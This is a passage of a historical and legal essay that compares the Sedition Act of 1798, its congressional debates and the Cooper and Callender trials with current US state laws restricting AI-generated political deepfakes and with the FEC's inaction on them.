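# The Sedition Act of 1798 and the restriction of AI-generated political misinformation

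## The Sedition Act of 1798 and today's laws on AI-made political content

The Sedition Act of 1798 was a U.S. federal law that made it a crime to publish false, scandalous and malicious writing against the government, either house of Congress or the president. President John Adams signed it on 14 July 1798, and it expired on 3 March 1801. Federal prosecutors used it mainly against opposition editors and politicians.

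Since 2019, a majority of American states have passed laws on political misinformation that someone has made or altered with AI. Political misinformation means false or misleading content about candidates, officials or elections, whether or not its author knows it is false. These AI content laws apply to images, audio and video, and they ban such material, require a label on it, or oblige online platforms to deal with it. When a federal judge blocked most of a California ban in 2024, he relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 case in which the Supreme Court condemned the Sedition Act of 1798.

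### Two parties and a naval war

The United States had no political parties when George Washington became president in 1789. They grew out of a quarrel in his cabinet, as Koch recounts in *Founding Freedoms on Trial* (2026). Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, wanted the federal government to take over the states' war debts, set up a national bank and tax imports. Thomas Jefferson, the secretary of state, thought such a strong central government would come to resemble the English Crown. Hamilton's supporters became the Federalists, who tended to be wealthier and to make their living from foreign trade. Jefferson's supporters became the Democratic-Republicans, or Republicans (not today's party of that name), who tended to be poorer and more rural and dominated the South.

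The war between revolutionary France and Britain deepened the division between Federalists and Republicans. Federalists leaned towards Britain, their main trading partner, and Republicans towards France, which had helped the Americans win independence. In 1794 the Washington administration signed the Jay Treaty with Britain, and France retaliated by attacking American merchant ships. Between October 1796 and June 1797 French privateers captured 316 of them, about 6% of the merchant fleet, according to Slack and Solomon's *First Amendment Teacher Guide*. By May 1798 Americans knew that a diplomatic mission to France had failed, and many Federalists wanted open war. The two countries then fought a naval war that neither declared.

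Adams, a Federalist, had beaten Jefferson, a Republican, in the election of 1796, and under the rules of the time the runner-up became vice president. Newspapers openly took sides. Washington had complained in 1795 that truth was "so enveloped in mist, and false representation" that it was hard to find. Republicans accused Federalists of plotting to bring back a British-style monarchy, while Federalists accused Republican papers of spreading misinformation and turning the public against its leaders in a time of danger. In 1798 a Federalist congressman beat a Republican colleague with a cane on the House floor, and a crowd of several hundred tried to burn down the home of a prominent critic of Adams.

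That summer the Federalist majority in Congress passed four laws known as the Alien and Sedition Acts. The Naturalization Act raised the residence requirement for citizenship from five years to 14. The Alien Friends Act and the Alien Enemies Act let the president arrest and deport foreigners. The Alien Enemies Act is still law, and President Trump invoked it in 2025. The Sedition Act was the only one of the four directed at citizens.

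### The Act, clause by clause

Section 1 dealt with organised resistance. In the text reproduced in Varsity Tutors' *The Sedition Act of 1798*, it applied to people who "unlawfully combine or conspire together" to oppose the government's lawful measures, impede the operation of a law, or frighten a federal officer out of doing his duty. It also applied to anyone who advised or attempted a riot or insurrection, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The penalty was a fine of up to $5,000 and six months to five years in prison.

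Section 2 made the Act notorious. On paper, a prosecutor had to prove four things. The accused had to have written, printed, uttered or published something, or knowingly helped to do so. The writing had to be "false, scandalous and malicious". It had to be directed against the government of the United States, either house of Congress, or the president. And the accused had to have acted for one of the purposes listed in the Act, which Teaching American History's *Alien and Sedition Acts* gives in full. Some of these purposes, such as stirring up sedition or encouraging people to resist a law, were close to what section 1 covered. Others were much broader, and included defaming the government, exciting the people's hatred against it, or bringing it "into contempt or disrepute". Almost any attack on a sitting president in an election year is meant to do the last of these. The maximum penalty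 was a fine of $2,000 and two years in prison. Slack and Solomon put $2,000 in 1798 at nearly $42,000 in 2020 dollars.

The Sedition Act's list of protected officers left out the vice president, who was then Jefferson, leader of the opposition and Adams's likely rival in 1800. Whatever the drafters intended, a printer could go to prison under section 2 for publishing a malicious falsehood about Adams but not for publishing one about Jefferson. The omission may have been innocent, since the vice president had few duties beyond presiding over the Senate.

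Section 3 gave the accused two protections. Under the truth defence, they could "give in evidence" the truth of what they had published, and had to be acquitted if they proved it. The jury also had the right "to determine the law and the fact, under the direction of the ..." (statute reprinted in *Sedition Act of 1798*), so jurors were to decide both whether the accused had published the writing and whether it was a criminal libel.

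Section 4 set the Act to expire on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began. Slack and Solomon see a "baldly political motive" in this date, because if the Federalists lost the election, their opponents could not use the law against them. A defender could answer that an emergency law ought to have an end date. Both can be true, though the end of an emergency does not usually coincide with the end of a presidential term.

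These terms were mild by the standard of the English law that the colonists had inherited. A statute of 1275 had punished "false news or tales" that might set the people against the king. In 1606 the Star Chamber, a royal court, removed the requirement of falsity, so a true accusation against the Crown's officers became as punishable as a false one. Parliament let the system of licensing books before publication lapse in 1694, so by the eighteenth century freedom of the press in England meant that a printer needed no permission to publish but could still be punished afterwards.

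The Federalists kept that idea of press freedom but softened the punishment. Their Act required falsity and malice, admitted truth as a defence, and capped the fine and prison term, which the common law had left to the judge. The Jack Miller Center's *The Alien and Sedition Acts* argues that the Act itself, not the opposition to it, was the greatest advance for free speech in the affair. That is a fair reading of the text of section 3, although its jury provision was less of an advance because Parliament had already given English juries a similar power in 1792. Slack and Solomon, who also examine the trials, conclude that the truth defence was ineffective in practice.

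### Seditious libel and its neighbours

Section 2 punished a version of seditious libel, the crime of publishing matter that lowers public esteem for the government or its officers. Several other wrongs resemble it but work differently. A fictional state governor running for re-election, Ruth Hale, can illustrate the differences.

If a pamphleteer writes that Hale's administration is a nest of petty tyrants who have ruined the state and deserve the people's contempt, that is seditious libel under the old common law. The injury is to public confidence in the government, and the state prosecutes without having to show that any particular person lost anything.

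Defamation law protects a person's reputation. If a newspaper falsely reports that Hale took $10,000 from a paving company, the report harms her as an individual. She can sue for damages, as anyone else could over a similar story.

Fraud is the use of a lie to obtain something of value from someone who believes it. A man commits fraud if he emails Hale's supporters, asks for donations to her campaign and keeps the money. The victims are the donors, and Hale's reputation may be unharmed.

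A forged document misrepresents its origin. Suppose someone uses the governor's stationery to type a letter ordering that ballots be shredded, then copies her signature. The wrong lies in passing the letter off as hers, so it would still be a forgery if she had given such an order by telephone.

Impersonation is the same deceit carried out live. For example, a caller who can imitate voices might phone a polling station, claim to be Governor Hale and tell the staff to close two hours early.

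Suppose a political opponent uses AI to make a video in which Hale appears to confess to the bribe. The video harms her reputation, as defamation does. It passes for a genuine recording, like the forged letter, and imitates her face and voice, like the telephone call. If a plea for donations follows, there may be fraud too. The video also lowers the public's opinion of a serving governor, which was the central injury in seditious libel. Defenders of AI content laws stress the resemblance to forgery and impersonation, crimes whose punishment few people regard as a threat to free debate. Critics point out that the laws very often protect people in office.

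### Deepfakes and three kinds of law

A video like that is a deepfake, meaning image, audio or video made or altered by AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The Free Speech Center's *Political Deepfakes and Elections* adds that the result must be realistic enough for viewers to believe it. Some definitions are wider. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of American politics, counts any realistic portrayal of something that did not occur, according to *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026). The difference can affect which content a law covers. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Gardner and Cleland, 2026) reports, citing the Los Angeles County registrar, that someone used AI to manipulate footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary, feeding claims of fraud. A statute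 that protects only candidates from false depiction might not cover that footage.

Making a deepfake once required training a neural network on hundreds or thousands of pictures of the target. Gardner and Cleland described the November 2026 midterms as the first national election in which the technology was cheap, convincing and available on nearly everyone's phone. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had found at least 164 of that cycle's political ads created or enhanced with AI, at a cost of nearly $80 million. About seven in ten carried no notice that AI had been used. The figures come from the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026), with the caution that the count includes harmless uses and does not show how many ads misled anyone.

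State laws on this material fall into three kinds, and California enacted one of each in 2024.

A ban makes it unlawful to distribute certain deepfakes, usually in a fixed period before an election. California's AB 2839 covered deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote and applied to people who reposted it as well as those who made it. Texas's 2019 law makes it a misdemeanour to create and distribute a political deepfake within 30 days of an election. Minnesota forbids unauthorised deepfakes of candidates, labelled or not, when the distributor intends to injure the candidate or influence the result, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Minnesota's law also allows a court to issue an order against anyone reasonably believed to be about to break it. Such an order is a restraint before publication, which the Federalists deliberately did not impose.

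Maryland's ban, in force since June 2026, has the most elaborate conditions. The accused must have acted knowingly or recklessly, and with an intent such as influencing how someone votes. The fake must look or sound genuine and convey materially false information. The law does not define "harm", but it requires actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, so misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically violate the ban.

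A labelling law allows the content to circulate as long as it carries a warning. California's AB 2355 prescribes the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Colorado also requires the file itself to record the tool used and the date and time of creation, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Voters learn from the label how an ad was made, but the ad's accusations may still be entirely false.

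California's AB 2655 required large social media services to block or label election deepfakes and to set up a complaint system, and it let candidates and officials sue services that did not comply. A court blocked the law after X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, sued. Maryland's new law, by contrast, lets the state's election administrator ask a court to order the removal of misinformation about voting, but the order cannot be against a service that merely hosts other people's posts.

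Some states treat a person's likeness as a kind of property. In Montana and Virginia, people have rights in their own face and voice, and a candidate can sue over an imitation much as a company can sue over its trademark, according to Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). States also differ in who can enforce the law. In most, the depicted candidate can sue whoever paid for the ad. California has let anyone sue. In Maryland only the state can act, which is closest to the Sedition Act, enforced through government prosecution.

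The penalties range from small fines to prison. Louisiana's labelling law of June 2026 provides for a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both, when a missing label damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters. Section 2 of the Sedition Act set the same maximums. Maryland's maximum penalties, $5,000 and five years, match those in section 1. The coincidence should not carry much weight, since two centuries of inflation have made the modern fines far lighter, though the maximum prison terms are just as long.

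### How many states, and what the federal government has done

In June 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with laws on AI content in elections. Twenty-eight had labelling rules, and three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) had bans that apply even to labelled content. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, also counted 31 but classed Oregon's law as a ban. Ryan reports that Ballotpedia counted 33 states that had enacted such laws by the end of July, though those in Massachusetts and Hawaii were no longer in effect. The totals are more alike than the lists behind them, because MultiState's 31 includes laws that courts have blocked. Most of the states acted recently. In *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for these laws, counted only five states that had acted before 2024.

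Most of the statutes exempt satire and news reporting, and most of those with a time limit apply for 90 days before an election. They otherwise have little in common. Louisiana's labelling law, for example, requires a warning on a fake of a candidate for mayor but not on one of a candidate for Congress, because it excludes candidates for federal office.

Congress has passed no law to fill such gaps. Wiley Rein's lawyers wrote at the end of June 2026 that federal law did not yet regulate these ads. In July, Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced the AI Ads Act, which would ban the use of AI-made content to fraudulently misrepresent candidates. IANS's *Bill Targets Fraudulent AI Political Ads* (2026) explains that existing federal law on misrepresentation covers only matters "damaging" to the candidate, and that the bill would drop that word.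 This matters for even-handedness because the law would then cover fakes that flatter a candidate as well as those that hurt one.

Other members of Congress have instead pushed for a federal law that would override state rules on AI. When Montana became the 25th state with an election deepfake law, Public Citizen was already warning that Congress threatened to undo the states' work. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, written as Maryland's ban became law, complained that the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress were still trying to undo it.

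The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the campaign finance laws, is the most obvious agency to regulate AI-made political content. Its chair told Axios (2024) in August 2024 that it would propose no rules on AI in political advertising that year. Campaigns & Elections' *What Can Political Pros Expect From the FEC This Year?* reports the commission's position that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already applies. But the ban's rule against posing as another candidate's campaign binds only candidates and their agents, not private citizens who make fakes.

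For most of the next two years, the FEC could not have written rules or punished anyone in any case. It needs four members' votes to act, and the Federal Election Commission (2026) told a federal court in January that it had been without a quorum as of 1 May 2025. Stalled enforcement matters doubled in a year, from 154 to 307, according to the acting chair's figures, quoted by Public Citizen. In July a Republican and a Democrat in the House asked the FEC, the Justice Department and two security agencies to protect the midterms against AI, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Lawler (2026). Four weeks before the election the commission still had only two members, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). A Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate only after the election, in a party-line vote on 1 December, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally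 Get a Senate Vote* (2026). Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026) gave 7 December as the expected date of confirmation.

In 1798, a national government controlled by one party punished false attacks on itself, regardless of how they were made. Today, dozens of state legislatures regulate a particular technique, mostly by requiring labels, and the national government has largely stayed out. Yet the newer laws depend on assumptions that the Federalists also made: that political falsehood is a public danger, that a court can tell it from truth and determine the speaker's intent, and that officials will enforce the rule against friends and opponents alike. Americans tested those assumptions between 1798 and 1801, and most came to regret the results. Which of the lessons they drew apply to fabricated videos, and which apply only to laws against criticizing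 the government?

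## Falsehood as a public danger: the case made in 1798

The House of Representatives debated the sedition bill from 5 to 10 July 1798 and passed it by 44 votes to 41. Senator James Lloyd of Maryland had first proposed a crime of peacetime treason, punishable by death, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Sedition Act Trials*. The Senate dropped that proposal but still sent the House a bill that punished defaming the president whether the words were true or false. Robert Goodloe Harper, a Federalist from South Carolina, then rewrote the bill to allow truth as a defence, but Republicans opposed the milder version just as strongly.

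Federalist congressmen defended the bill in the House, and Federalist judges later defended the Act in their charges to grand juries, the speeches instructing the citizens who would decide whether to indict. None of them set out the whole argument in order, but it was roughly this. A republic rests on public opinion. Organised falsehood was corrupting that opinion, and replies came too late to repair the damage. Juries could tell a malicious lie from an honest opinion. Congress could therefore punish the lie and leave liberty intact.

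### What the Federalists pointed to

John Allen, a Federalist from Connecticut, gave the first speech for the bill and read newspapers aloud as evidence. One was the *Aurora*, which Benjamin Franklin Bache, a grandson of Benjamin Franklin, published in Philadelphia, then the national capital. In late June the paper had told its readers that America was making war on France for refusing to negotiate, just as the French foreign minister was setting a date for talks with Elbridge Gerry, the one American envoy still in Paris. Allen thought Bache wanted to persuade people that their government was rejecting a chance for peace. He also quoted a printer who had asked whether there was "any alternative" between abandoning the Constitution and "resistance".

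Federalists had been complaining about Bache for months. In April Abigail Adams, the president's wife, wrote to her sister about the "wicked and base" abuse in his paper and predicted that nothing would have any effect until Congress passed a sedition bill (reprinted in Macmillan's *Documenting the American Promise*). Bache had asked in print how John Adams had protected liberty, and had answered that he did it by writing in favour of monarchy. Before the Act existed, Timothy Pickering, the secretary of state, had Bache charged under the common law with libelling the president (Granahan 2024, *The Sedition Act of 1798 as a Federalist Legal Instrument*). Bache died of yellow fever before his trial. On the day the president signed the Act, the Philadelphia Aurora ran a satirical notice, *Advertisement Extraordinary!!!*, for a "thinking club" that would soon open at the sign of the Muzzle in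 Gag Street, where no member could think for longer than fifteen minutes.

Most of this was opinion or abuse. The report about Gerry, however, made a checkable claim, and it was closer to the truth than Allen allowed. Gerry had no authority to negotiate alone, but the French were looking for a way out of the quarrel. That autumn George Logan, a Pennsylvania Republican who had gone to Paris on his own initiative, came home with French promises to lift their embargo, free American prisoners and negotiate in good faith. *A Republic Goes to War*, a 2023 history of the period's fears of foreign influence, adds that the administration had already learned of the concessions through its own diplomats.

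### A republic rests on public opinion

Federalists thought that an elected government, unlike a king with an army, could not survive being despised, because it depended almost entirely on the confidence of the people who chose it. Alexander Addison, in *Liberty of speech, and of the press*, a charge he gave to Pennsylvania grand juries in 1798, reasoned that public opinion directs what people do, so whoever controls the press controls the country. George Washington admired the charge enough to send a copy to John Marshall, the future chief justice.

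William Paterson, a Supreme Court justice, made a similar argument to a Vermont grand jury that October. Libels on the government, he told the jurors, "destroy confidence, excite distrust", and no government could last long if it left those who spread them unpunished. He also thought these libels injured the public, since the people had created the government and given it its powers.

This argument rested on a particular idea of the voter's role. The legal scholar James P. Martin explains that Federalists believed the people deliberated only through their representatives (reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, supplementary material to *American Constitutionalism*, 2013). Citizens could vote and petition, but when newspapers and political clubs claimed to speak for the public between elections, Federalists saw them as unelected minorities intruding on a debate that belonged to Congress.

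John Nicholas, a Virginia Republican, agreed that a free government depended on public opinion, but he argued that the bill would frighten the people who supplied the information voters needed to judge their rulers. Albert Gallatin of Pennsylvania, later treasury secretary under Jefferson, asked for proof that confidence in the government had collapsed. He asked whether abuse in certain newspapers had left the president unable to execute the laws, and whether "newspaper paragraphs" had left congressmen unable to vote according to their consciences. The second question was awkward for the majority because it was about to pass the bill it wanted.

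### Organised falsehood was corrupting it

Allen claimed that some printers were telling lies and working together. He told the House that the French revolutionaries had taken care to seize all the presses at the start, and had used them on "the poor, the ignorant, the passionate, and the vicious". He said that America's own Jacobins (the name of the most radical French party, which Federalists applied to Republicans) meant to keep hold of the same weapon, and "it is our business to wrest it from them". Allen was openly presenting a law against falsehood as a way to take the press away from a party.

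Harper's version was more careful. Opponents had asked why the government now needed a sedition law after managing without one for nine years. In the debate extracts collected in EDSITEment's *Certain Crimes Against the United States* (2018), he replied that the country had been at peace but was now close to war with a nation that boasted of its "diplomatic skill". He had no doubt that France was using this skill inside America through corrupt partisans and "hired presses". This was a belief, and it is hard to see how a printer could have disproved it.

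Federalists too easily inferred foreign influence from opinions they disliked. *A Republic Goes to War* (2023) gives an example from 1797. Samuel Cabell, a Virginia congressman, wrote to his constituents regretting Adams's election and mocking the idea of war with France. A federal grand jury accused him of spreading "unfounded calumnies" at a time of real public danger, and of trying to increase foreign influence. The jurors cited no specific crime. Plenty of Virginians shared Cabell's views, so French payment was not needed to explain his letter. In the House, Harrison Gray Otis, a Massachusetts Federalist, similarly treated a speech by Edward Livingston of New York as a symptom of "the French mania", and spoke of purifying the country from "the sources of pollution".

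Republicans made accusations like these too. In a letter at least as wild as anything Allen had read out, Joseph McDowell of North Carolina told his constituents that the peace negotiations were a sham and that the real plan was to rescue Britain and bring monarchy to America.

Livingston's more serious answer was that the framers of the Constitution had foreseen that a majority might one day become hostile to free government and try to suppress the only means by which the people could find out. The danger to public opinion might therefore come from those in power, and the bill would put them in charge of the remedy. Gallatin added that if the law silenced the opposition's papers, the public would hear "but one side of the question", which would also deceive them.

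### Replies come too late

Federalists could have answered the lies in their own newspapers, and they held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Their speeches explained why rebuttal was not enough mostly by analogy. Harper asked whether a man who had been healthy for nine years should refuse medicine when he felt a disease coming on. The *Gazette of the United States*, a Federalist paper, compared Republican libels to the bad air of a city with yellow fever, which had killed thousands in Philadelphia five years earlier. Both analogies implied that rebuttal could not stop falsehood any more than it could stop a disease.

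Paterson came closer to an argument when he told his grand jury that printed lies last longer and travel further than spoken ones. A House committee made a related legal argument in 1799, when it defended the Act against petitions for repeal. Everyone accepted that the government could punish sedition, so the committee wrote that it would be absurd if the government could not prevent sedition by punishing the writings that led to it.

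This argument had some merit. News from Europe came by sailing ship and arrived weeks or months old, so a false report about France could shape a debate long before anyone in Philadelphia could check it. But prosecution took longer than a printed reply. Matthew Lyon, a Vermont congressman, had his offending letter printed on 31 July 1798, and Paterson's grand jury indicted him on 5 October. Anyone who wanted to answer Lyon could have done so in the next week's paper. A criminal law can work faster than a reply only if it scares people out of publishing.

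Nicholas warned that the law would scare honest printers: "It is not lying that will be suppressed, but the truth." A printer who knew a story was true might be unable to prove it "to the satisfaction of a court of justice", and so would leave it out.

Livingston, as quoted by Granahan, thought the government's right response to a false charge was "to disprove the fact" and not "to prosecute the man who makes the charge". Gallatin went further, arguing that a government that punished writers for attacking its measures was admitting it could not defend those measures any other way. Thomas Claiborne, another Virginia Republican, thought slanders on the president would carry no weight, while true charges ought to appear in print. Claiborne was too optimistic, since political slander plainly did carry weight in the 1790s, and both parties spent money on printing it.

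### Juries can tell a lie from an opinion

Nicholas challenged the Federalists to say where liberty of the press ended and "licentiousness", their word for its abuse, began. Otis replied that an honest jury could draw the line by deciding whether a statement was false and whether its author meant harm. He answered the fear that party feeling would make impartial juries impossible by saying that a libeller whom twelve honest men would not acquit ought to be convicted.

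James Iredell, a Supreme Court justice, gave the fullest judicial defence of the safeguards in *Charge to the Grand Jury, in Case of Fries*. He told a Pennsylvania grand jury in 1799 that falsehood and malice had to "combine" before anyone could be convicted. On his reading, the Act spared careless or honest mistakes, as well as malicious statements that were true, and punished only "a wilful and atrocious falsehood". If courts had applied the law as Iredell described it, they would have punished much less than they did.

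Gallatin told the House that political writing nearly always mixes facts with opinions, and that no witness can prove an opinion true. For example, he believed that the sedition bill was unconstitutional and designed for party purposes. If he published that opinion and the administration prosecuted him, he asked, would a jury of the administration's friends hesitate to call it false and malicious? What evidence could he bring to change their minds?

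The objection had two parts, one about knowledge and one about power, and Otis had not really answered either. He trusted in honest jurors, but federal marshals selected them. *The Invention of First Amendment Federalism* identifies jury selection as the basic problem Gallatin raised in the debates. Nicholas pointed out that the president appointed both the marshals and the judges, so in a trial for libelling the president, everyone except the accused would owe his place, directly or indirectly, to the president himself. Livingston made the same point by reading aloud from a book in which John Adams, before becoming president, had warned that a party in power would appoint compliant judges and use the courts for electioneering.

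### Lies may therefore be punished

Federalists thought that if all this was right, the constitutional question was easy to answer. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge "the freedom of speech, or of the press". Otis said that these words had their settled English meaning, which ruled out licensing but not punishment after publication. Samuel Dana of Connecticut asked whether the Constitution's framers could have meant to guarantee "the liberty of lying against the Government". Iredell later told his grand jury that protecting wilful falsehood would "make the freedom of liars greater than that of men of truth and integrity".

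Iredell and the House committee of 1799 also argued from the wording of the amendment, which bars laws "respecting" an establishment of religion but laws "abridging" the freedom of the press. They reasoned that the different words must mean different things, so Congress could legislate about the press as long as it left the press free. Nathaniel Macon, a Republican from North Carolina, thought instead that religion and the press were under the same prohibition, and that if Congress could get around it for the press, it could go on to set up a national church.

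Arguing against Benjamin Franklin's grandson, Harper cited Franklin himself, who had written that the liberty of the press could not exist without "the liberty of the cudgel". Harper took this to mean that the law must restrain both. The Federal Judicial Center points out that Franklin was writing about attacks on private people, not criticism of the government.

Gallatin called the English definition of press freedom "an insulting evasion". He argued that the Federalists were telling printers they could publish whatever they liked, but would be punished for anything against the government. James Madison developed this argument at length two years later.

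Yet Republicans did not generally claim that lies about politicians deserved protection everywhere. Nicholas admitted that he would not object to a rule against publishing falsehoods if it were safe to adopt one. Macon said that the states had "complete power on the subject". Much of the Republican case was that the Constitution had given Congress no authority over the press, and Otis pointed out that Republican states used their own authority to restrict speech. Virginia's constitution declared that only despotic governments restrained the press, but a Virginia law of 1792 punished anyone who wrote or spoke in favour of setting up a separate government there.

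### Which fears had substance

French interference in American politics was real. In 1793 Edmond Genet, the French minister to the United States, threatened to appeal to the American people over Washington's head. In 1796 Pierre Adet, a later French minister, urged Americans to vote for Jefferson in letters he published in Bache's *Aurora*. Federalists therefore had grounds for linking the paper to French influence. That December, in a farewell speech to the departing American minister, the head of the French government warned Americans against "perfidious persons" who wanted to lead them back to slavery. Adams read this as an attempt to turn the people against their government, which seems fair. *A Republic Goes to War* also describes French and Spanish schemes to detach the western territories, and French privateers were still seizing American ships.

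Adet, however, had signed his letters. Voters knew that a French diplomat was telling them how to vote, and they elected Adams. Adet's interference was a diplomatic problem, and a law against false and malicious writing would hardly have applied to it, since a request to vote for Jefferson is not a false statement. The same is true of much of what alarmed Allen.

There was less evidence for the fear of a French landing. Federalists repeatedly cited the threat of invasion to justify the laws of that summer, but by October Adams was telling his secretary of war that he saw no more prospect of a French army in America than in heaven. There was even less evidence of an alliance between France and Republican printers. Republicans admired France, and some were on friendly terms with its agents, but they had their own reasons to oppose a war, a larger army and the taxes to pay for both. *A Republic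 Goes to War* concludes that Federalists sincerely believed the danger justified every step they took. Historians disagree more about the wider programme. HistoryNet reports that some see legitimate security concerns behind the two acts on deporting foreigners, while others conclude that the Naturalization Act and the Sedition Act were blatant efforts to destroy the Republican Party, which had many immigrant supporters.

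The Federalists were probably both sincere and self-interested. They conflated a foreign power's meddling, false reports of fact, and hostile opinions about the president. They had good evidence of the meddling and some evidence of false reports, but the law they wrote was most useful against the opinions.

### California's reasons in 2024

California's legislators gave their reasons in AB 2839, the 2024 ban on deceptive election content that a federal judge largely blocked. They found that the state was entering its first AI election, in which AI-generated disinformation would "pollute" what voters saw and heard. They warned that voters would no longer know which images, audio or video to trust, and that a fake could reach millions of Californians in seconds and could skew a result or undermine trust in the ballot count.

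Harper pointed to the approach of war as what had changed, while California's legislators pointed to a new technology. Both feared for public confidence and thought that ordinary debate could not keep up with falsehoods. California had the stronger case about debate, because a forged recording that appears on the eve of an election may leave its victim only a few hours to respond, whereas the Federalists had a weekly or daily press and two years until the next presidential vote.

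The California findings differ from the 1798 arguments in their examples and suspected culprits. The legislators described a false image of a candidate taking a bribe, a fake video of an election official admitting that voting machines are insecure, and an imitation of the governor's voice sending people to the wrong polling place. Allen had no comparable examples to read to the House. Gallatin's question about how anyone could prove an opinion has little force here, because whether the governor made the call is a matter of fact. Harper blamed agents paid by a foreign power, while California's legislators observed that candidates and parties were already making deepfakes.

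Macon's main objection also applies to few of today's AI content laws. He denied that Congress could punish libels but accepted that the states could, and nearly all of these laws are state laws. They can be challenged under the First Amendment only because the Supreme Court began applying the amendment's free speech guarantee to the states in the 1920s.

Nicholas's worry is harder to dismiss. Besides forged bribes and wrong polling places, AB 2839 covered deceptive content "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate". The Federalists had used similar terms when they punished writing that brought a president "into contempt or disrepute". A person who posts an altered video to ridicule a governor has to guess, as Bache's fellow printers did, whether a court will recognize it as a joke.

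## Truth as a defence, and what counts as false

Most defendants in the Sedition Act trials tried to win acquittal by proving that what they had published was true, and according to the Federal Judicial Center none succeeded. The reasons are clearest in two trials from the spring of 1800. Samuel Chase presided over both; he was a Supreme Court justice, and the justices then also travelled the country holding federal trials.

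### Thomas Cooper's handbill

Thomas Cooper, an English-born lawyer who had briefly edited a Pennsylvania newspaper, once asked Adams for a government job. When an anonymous Federalist dismissed him as a disappointed office seeker, Cooper answered in a handbill. He admitted applying, but said that Adams had then been only "in the infancy of political mistake". At that time, Cooper wrote, Adams had not yet threatened the country with a standing army, saddled it with a permanent navy, borrowed money at 8% "in time of peace", or interfered with a court to have a sailor named Jonathan Robbins handed over to the British.

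The charge about Robbins was the most serious. Britain wanted him for murder aboard one of its warships, the *Hermione*, and said his real name was Thomas Nash. He said he was an American whom the British navy had forced into service. Adams advised a federal judge in South Carolina to hand him over under the Jay Treaty, and the British hanged him.

Cooper acted as his own lawyer and gave the court a list of twelve facts he meant to prove. The first, in the copy of his plea on DocsTeach, a National Archives teaching site, was that Adams had let the public understand he would give offices only to people who conformed to his views. Cooper also wanted the president to testify, but Chase refused to summon him. Cooper told the court he had always known that the king of England could do no wrong, but had not known until then that the president "had the same attribute" (quoted in EDSITEment, 2018).

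Chase's instructions to the jury greatly weakened the truth defence. Although the Act punished only false writing, he told the jurors that the prosecution had to prove only that Cooper had published the handbill and had done so with intent to defame. Cooper had to prove that what he had written was true.

Cooper also had to prove every charge "to the marrow", Chase said, and if he made three assertions and proved only two, he failed. Even proving that Adams had interfered with a court and had given Robbins up against law and mercy would not be enough unless Cooper also proved that Robbins was a native-born American whom the British had forced to serve. The Federal Judicial Center traces this rule to long-established British procedure in libel cases. It stopped a libeller from protecting one damaging lie by surrounding it with true statements. But a political handbill makes many claims, and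 under Chase's rule its author could be convicted for failing to prove just one of them.

Whether several of Cooper's claims were true depended on how one described undisputed facts. Chase did not dispute that the government was borrowing at 8%, but he denied that this was "in time of peace", because French and American ships were fighting. He told the jury that Cooper had therefore published "an untruth, knowing it to be an untruth". Cooper could have replied that Congress had never declared war. On the standing army, Chase reasoned that the United States could not have one because the Constitution limits military funding to two years at a time, and that anyone who said otherwise was either very ignorant or trying to deceive. On the navy, he asked who was not in favour of one, which made the charge sound true and harmless, but it stayed in the case.

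Cooper did have documents about Robbins, and he read out a report from Adams to the House and a letter from the secretary of state, which showed that the president had advised and directed the handover. Chase answered that "subsequent facts could not excuse" what Cooper had written earlier. This is hard to reconcile with a defence of truth, since a statement is no less true if its author finds the proof later. Chase then ruled that the treaty had obliged Adams to act as he did, so there had been no improper interference. He was deciding as a point of law a question that the two parties were arguing about in an election year.

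Cooper was probably wrong about who Robbins was. Robbins had said he was born in Danbury, Connecticut, but officials there found no trace of him. Chase also told the jurors to acquit if they thought Cooper had written without malice, but they convicted him in less than an hour. He received six months in prison and a $400 fine.

### James Callender's book

Chase travelled from Philadelphia to Maryland and then to Richmond, Virginia, where he tried James Callender. Callender, a Scottish journalist who made his living writing for the Republican press, had written *The Prospect Before Us* to help Jefferson win the presidency. The indictment, as printed in *United States v. Callender* (Circuit Court, D. Virginia), quotes about twenty passages, most of them plain abuse. Callender called Adams a "hoary headed incendiary" and "a professed aristocrat", and wrote that his hands were "reeking with the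 blood" of a poor Connecticut sailor, meaning Robbins.

A grand jury indicted Callender on 24 May and his trial took place on 3 June. His lawyers asked Chase to wait until November, because their witnesses lived as far away as New Hampshire and South Carolina. One was William Gardner, who was expected to say that he had lost his post as a federal loan commissioner for refusing to sign an address praising Adams. Another was the judge to whom Adams had written about Robbins. Chase allowed a delay of a few days. Philip Nicholas, Virginia's attorney general and one of Callender's lawyers, pointed out that under the rule that a defendant must prove everything, the absence of one witness would convict Callender even if the defence proved eighteen charges out of nineteen.

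George Hay, another of the defence lawyers, argued that because the Act punished false statements of fact, the court needed a way to tell facts from opinions. He proposed that a statement of fact is one "susceptible of direct and positive evidence", and that everything else is opinion. Witnesses can settle whether a man stole a horse, but it is hard to see what evidence could settle whether Adams's presidency had been "one continued tempest of malignant passions". The same speeches that convinced Callender of the president's bad temper would convince a Federalist of his patriotism. To test the claim that Adams had "reversed all his principles", a court would first have to establish what his principles had been, and people had argued about that for years. Hay thought the right to prove the truth was worthless on such questions, because "a jury of one party" would not believe the proof and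 a jury of the other would not need it.

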